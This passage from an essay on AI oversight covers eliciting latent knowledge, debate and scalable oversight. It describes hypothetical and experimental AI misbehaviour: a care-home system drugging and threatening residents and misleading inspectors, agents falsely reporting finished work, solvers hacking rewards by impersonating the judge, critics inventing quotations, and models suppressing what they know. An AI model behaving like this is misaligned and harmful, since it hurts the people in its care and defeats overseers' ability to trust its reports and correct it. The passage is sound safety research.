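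One commenter doubted that this would work, because a system that prefers some outcomes to being shut down might still have a reason to influence the test. The patient wants an accurate result because it helps them get what they want. A system would have the same reason to want accuracy only if its developers had succeeded in giving it the conditional goal, which is again the inner alignment problem.

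Another commenter objected that the method would also reject good ideas the overseer hadn't expected. The best answer is to withhold only conditions the overseer cares about. Silence during the coffee-making might qualify, but using the kitchen kettle probably doesn't. If it were a condition, a system that found a better way to heat water would fail the test for no good reason.

### What a truthful "yes" leaves open

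Suppose an agent passes every check described above. It reads every line of three short files and truthfully reports that its review is complete. An overseer still can't tell whether the agent's objective was to review the files or to appear to have finished, because reading three short files is an easy way to do both.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that the second objective may come from goal misgeneralization. If the training tasks are easy enough that models always do the work they report, a model that learned to aim at claiming it did the work would behave perfectly until it met a task where the work was hard. They also suggest that graders in training may have rewarded convincing reports because they could not tell them from finished work. If an overseer thinks the two objectives are equally likely, and a model with either one would truthfully answer "yes" about the three files, that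 answer does not change the odds.

The overseer could learn more by assigning 300 long files, so that reading them all takes a lot of work but claiming to have read them takes no more than before. If the agent stops early and says it has finished, it probably wasn't aiming to complete the review. If it stops early and admits it, the report is accurate, but the agent might have wanted to finish and run out of time, or might have learned that admitting it earns a reward.

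## Judging where an objective would lead

An overseer who knew exactly what an agent's objective was would still have to judge where it would lead. For example, an AI system might run a care home and control its staff rota, medication orders, visiting hours and cameras. If the overseer examined the system's internals and found an objective that looked like "make the residents happy", they couldn't approve it just because it sounded good. They would first have to judge what the system would do to achieve it.

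The system's concept may not match the overseer's. Training might have produced a concept that covers contentment, smiling and mild sedation equally well. People have no word for this, so the closest label would be "happy", which would be wrong for a resident who is sedated but not content. The objective may also leave out most of what the overseer cares about. Even if the system has the right concept of happiness, its objective doesn't cover whether residents can leave, how long they live or what their families pay. Colognese raises both difficulties in *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*.

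The outcome also depends on what the system can do. If it can only choose the evening film, it will choose films that residents enjoy. If it also writes the medication orders, it could drug the residents. If it can mislead inspectors as well, it could keep drugging them after someone complains. The objective is the same in all three cases, so an overseer who approved it for a weak system would have to evaluate it again for a stronger one. This is true even if the overseer permits only objectives that they can evaluate.

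### Two ways to predict the outcome

Colognese suggests two ways to work out what outcome an objective would lead to. In *direct translation*, an overseer who understands the system's internals well enough converts the objective into a description of the relevant parts of the outcome. The other way uses a *predictive model* trained to turn an objective into a representation of the outcome, such as a video. This model could take the system's internals as input, or the overseer could use the system's own predictive model.

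In Colognese's example, the predictive model produces a video of people who look happy, but the video doesn't show that someone has forced them to look that way. The care home system might produce the same video by having staff cancel family visits for any resident who isn't smiling.

Direct translation could reveal this if the objective's target is smiling faces. A faithful translation would be "the residents are smiling", and an attentive overseer would ask why it omitted how they felt. But whoever builds the translator will probably use examples in which smiling residents were also happy, and "the residents are happy" fits those examples just as well. If the target is happiness, that translation is correct, but it describes only the target, not the drugs the system might use to reach it.

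A predictive model can also cover the means the system would use, because it has to predict the system's actions. It could still be wrong about how capable the system is. If its training examples all came from weak systems, it would predict that the system would choose films well. Even an accurate video would show a lounge full of smiling people, because the threats happen somewhere else.

Borrowing the system's own predictive model would solve the problem of capability, since that model is as good as the system's planning. But its predictions would be in the system's concepts, so the overseer would again have to translate them. Colognese notes that it would help to have a solution to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting at what a model has worked out but does not include in its output.

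### The vault and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's main part is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

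Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond, so people would rate it highly. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on staying ahead of a system searching for ways around them.

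Developers want to use the predictor to find out whether the diamond is still in the room, so they would add a *reporter*, a part of the network that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions. They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious.

Let z be the predictor's internal picture of the situation, v the predicted video and a the actions. Two very different reporters could come out of this training:

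direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

T converts the predictor's picture into human terms. H works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two give different answers only when the person would be wrong, as the forced smiles illustrate. Here the question is whether the residents are happy:

| What is happening | Human simulator | Direct translator | Can people label it correctly? |
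|---|---|---|---|
| The residents are happy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threats force them to smile, and a camera records one | No | No | Yes |
| Threats force them to smile, and no camera records them | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows can appear in training, and both reporters get them right. Only the third row could distinguish the reporters, but people would label it "happy". Langosco and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity between the cheese and the corner, and they resolved it by moving the cheese, which they could do because they always knew where it was.

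Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training examples, a perfect human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 100%, while a perfect direct translator scores 99%, so training would favour the human simulator.

### Attempts to get the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the proposal would fail. One such world, however unlikely, is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that works no matter how the predictor makes its predictions.

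The builder can try to get better labels. A member of staff could stage forced smiles that would fool colleagues, then label the video truthfully. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that imitates a very careful viewer, one who checks for every trick people could think of, would pass the test and still miss tricks that depend on things people don't know. In the vault, for instance, the system might corrupt a computer's memory by using a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered.

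The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor knows. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any research people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With limited resources, people and their assistants would understand less than the predictor does, and the reporter could imitate them.

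Other proposals favour the direct translator based on how it works rather than on the labels. A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, so developers could penalise complicated reporters. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor so large that translating its concepts is more complicated than simulating a person. Developers could also penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, but with a large enough predictor, translation may again need more than simulation.

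Another proposal rewards reporters that answer from the early stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor generates its video last, so a reporter that relies on the video would earn less reward. But a thief might rig the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. What people will believe is then settled before what will happen, so a reporter that predicts what people will believe can answer sooner than an honest one.

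The most promising idea was to compare answers across many situations. A human simulator might report threats in one video but not in a nearly identical one where the threats are slightly better hidden, and this inconsistency could expose it. Christiano and colleagues object that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, but they admit that this argument is far from conclusive. They found no complete solution, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that one exists for the worst case.

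The breaker's examples show only that a training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a network would learn direct translation simply because the predictor has already done most of the necessary computation. But an overseer could not tell which kind of reporter had been trained, even from a perfect score on questions people can check.

### Finding happiness in another model's concepts

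A direct translator needs a rule for converting the predictor's concepts into human ones. A model's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, and finding the match between two ontologies is called *ontology identification*.

Translating the predictor's variables into a person's concepts can be simple. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. The reporter then finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the three places contains it. Happiness looks much harder to translate. The care home system might represent residents by their heart rates, facial movements and chances of making a complaint, and predict all of these well without any variable for how a resident feels. A rule that recovers happiness from these variables might be very long, and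 people could check it only in cases they already understand.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones and may not look like concepts at all. They also expect difficulties beyond ontology identification, such as predictors that contain their own optimizers. In 2021 they didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

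In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts from the human side. He argues that people's values depend mostly on things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a smile is genuine. The overseer wants the residents to be happy, which is different from wanting to *believe* that they are happy. Suppose that smiling residents have so far been happy 95% of the time, so that

P(happy | smiling) = 0.95

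After the threats begin, nearly every resident smiles, but few are happy. An overseer who doesn't know about the threats still estimates 0.95. This outcome would be a success for a system that aims to maximise the overseer's estimate.

Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that they want killings kept out of the news. An overseer who ranks videos of the care home could similarly teach the system to keep its threats off camera. Ranking the system's actions instead would require people to predict the effects of actions they may not understand.

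A deeper difficulty is that a human concept may not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, no translation of that value into facts about the world can be correct. Happiness surely corresponds to something, but the overseer may have no settled view on whether a resident with severe dementia who smiles all day is happy. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only for answers that are not clearly wrong. That standard is reasonable for questions about a diamond, and probably about threats, but evaluating an objective will often involve less clear cases.

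### Would reading only the objectives be easier?

A system's objectives are a small part of what it knows, and for some purposes an overseer can read them without eliciting the rest. For example, an overseer can find out whether a system is planning to disable its off-switch without knowing what it has learned about proteins. If the overseer only wants to check whether an objective has *changed*, they don't need to translate it at all.

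The vault is a good test of this hope because its developers already know the system's objective. They wrote the search themselves, and it looks for actions whose predicted video people will rate highly. A perfect detector would add nothing to this, yet the developers still can't tell which plans protect the diamond. They can infer from the objective that tampering is possible, but to recognise a plan that tampers, they need the predictor's information about cameras and thieves.

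Reporting objectives may also be harder than reporting facts. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond partly because these concern the outside world rather than what the AI is "trying" to do. A reporter trained to name objectives would learn from systems whose objectives people had already identified. It might learn to name the objective a person would infer from a system's behaviour, which for a deceptive system would be the objective it pretends to have. So an overseer who wants to know only the objectives has less to find out, but faces the same obstacle in training the reporter. The overseer also still needs other knowledge to evaluate the reported objectives.

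### Debate and recursive assistance

Some of the difficulty comes simply from the amount there is to check, and here scalable oversight could help. Suppose the care home system has written a 2,000-page plan, and the overseer asks whether it would leave the residents happy. In a debate between two AI systems, training rewards the one that convinces the judge:

1. The first debater says yes and points to the predicted video.
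2. The second says no, because residents smile only to keep their visits.
3. The first denies that there is any such rule.
4. The second gives the number of the page where the rule appears.
5. The judge reads that page and decides.

The judge has read one of the 2,000 pages. This works because the second debater has a reason to look for the rule and can prove it exists.

*Recursive assistance* breaks the question into smaller ones. The overseer might ask what happens to residents who complain, whether they smile when they are alone, and which medicines the plan changes. AI assistants answer these questions, splitting them further until each piece is small enough for a person to check. The overseer then combines the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called *iterated amplification*, in which developers use the combined answers to train the assistant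 on the original hard question. They can then use the improved assistant on even harder questions.

Small errors can add up in this process, as they do when an overseer tries to find every objective. The method also depends on someone asking the right question. If nobody asks what happens to residents who don't smile, the overall verdict may be wrong even if every answer is correct. A debater trying to win has more reason to raise the point.

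### What the guarantees assume

A judge may need to check very little to settle a debate. For example, two debaters might disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks each of them for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, the mistake is in the second half, and if they disagree, there is a mistake in the first half. Each question halves the steps in dispute, so after ten questions only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

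Theorists generalise this idea by treating human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers any question put to it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the oracle is a function

O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}

which takes a question written as n binary digits and returns yes or no. The debaters and the judge are algorithms that can consult it, and the aim is to solve as many kinds of problem as possible with few consultations. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the cost of a debate as the smallest number of binary digits that a judge must read from the transcript to decide correctly. It concludes that even complex tasks may need very little human judgement.

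*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two other results, which concern the debaters' effort. In *doubly-efficient debate*, from 2023, the computation the honest debater needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and a dishonest debater gains no advantage from using exponentially more. *Prover-estimator debate*, from 2025, addresses *obfuscated arguments*, which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

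These guarantees preserve the oracle's answers even when those answers are wrong. If people would call a drugged resident happy even when asked the smallest and clearest question, debate would lead to the same wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by the person doing the checking. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 0.3 and 0.1, a false claim survives one round with probability at most 0.4, and five independent rounds with probability at most 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01. But if the same staged smile fools the person every time, the rounds are not independent and the extra ones add little.

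Training a system through debate requires further assumptions. Elasky and colleagues describe a proposed safety argument in which debate must supply a trusted reward, training must converge, the system must explore enough strategies, and obfuscated arguments must not win. Christiano and colleagues grant the most favourable assumptions about debate and amplification, but still conclude that a predictor might have information its overseers can't learn through these methods.

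### Experiments on debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement before and after the experiment. In the debate condition, they read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, one copy argued for one of the statements and the participant could ask it questions. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

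Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not change it significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). This supports the idea that an opponent helps people correct false beliefs, but the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined several participants' answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

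Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. With no beliefs planted in advance, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An overseer who hands the judging to a weaker AI could therefore get less accurate judgments with debate than without it.

Debate may help an AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in experiments where one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Hearing from the critic as well as the solver improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Further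 rounds of argument added nothing.

This pattern is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five combinations. It would also be difficult to use for the care home, because the overseer needs plans whose real outcomes are known to find out whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising bad plans.

The format may matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI consultants settle their disagreements step by step instead of competing. It reports that this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but did 2.8% to 3.7% worse than debate for stronger ones.

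These experiments used debate only to help a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model, which is a harder test because the model can learn to exploit the judge. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If r is the share of votes that accepted the solution, the rewards were

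solver: r

critic: 1 − r

so six votes in favour gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model played both roles. In the comparison condition there was no critic. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

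(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The higher peak is a modest benefit. Keeping the solver from getting worse matters more, since developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

The critic was not especially honest. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to at most 150 words. They think that critics will fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. (Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they did not train their debaters.)

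The team also tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver became about as accurate as usual. This is a mild test, as they acknowledge, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a learned objective. A separate experiment rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned this only slowly, although it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

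Mathematics suits debate because a critic can point to a faulty step. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to spot on questions without a definite answer. Whether a plan would make people happy is one such question. Debate is probably most useful to an evaluator for bringing out definite facts about the plan, such as whether it contains a rule about cancelling visits.

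### Models that know the answer and give a false one

Debate can only bring out what the debaters are willing to say, so researchers have looked for ways to get the truth from models that have the relevant knowledge but give false answers. They usually have to train such models themselves, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models whose developers had already trained them to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and suppress it.

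The simplest way to detect these falsehoods was to ask the censored model whether its answer was true. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model, which the researchers treated as the upper limit on performance. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that took fewer resources. The researchers also tried to make the models answer truthfully, but none of their techniques removed all the false answers.

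This is encouraging because nobody designed these models as a test, and the information in them was still fairly easy to extract. But people already know what happened at Tiananmen, so a reporter that outputs what a well-informed person would believe would do as well here as one that translates the model's internal information. Success therefore doesn't show that an overseer could learn something no person knows.

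Researchers could test for this with questions whose answers people will learn only later, such as the result of an experiment that is still running. A human simulator would give the experts' best guess, while a direct translator could give a more accurate answer if the model's predictions were better than theirs. Such tests can't cover every case that matters, because if the care home hides its threats well enough, nobody will ever learn that the smiles were forced.
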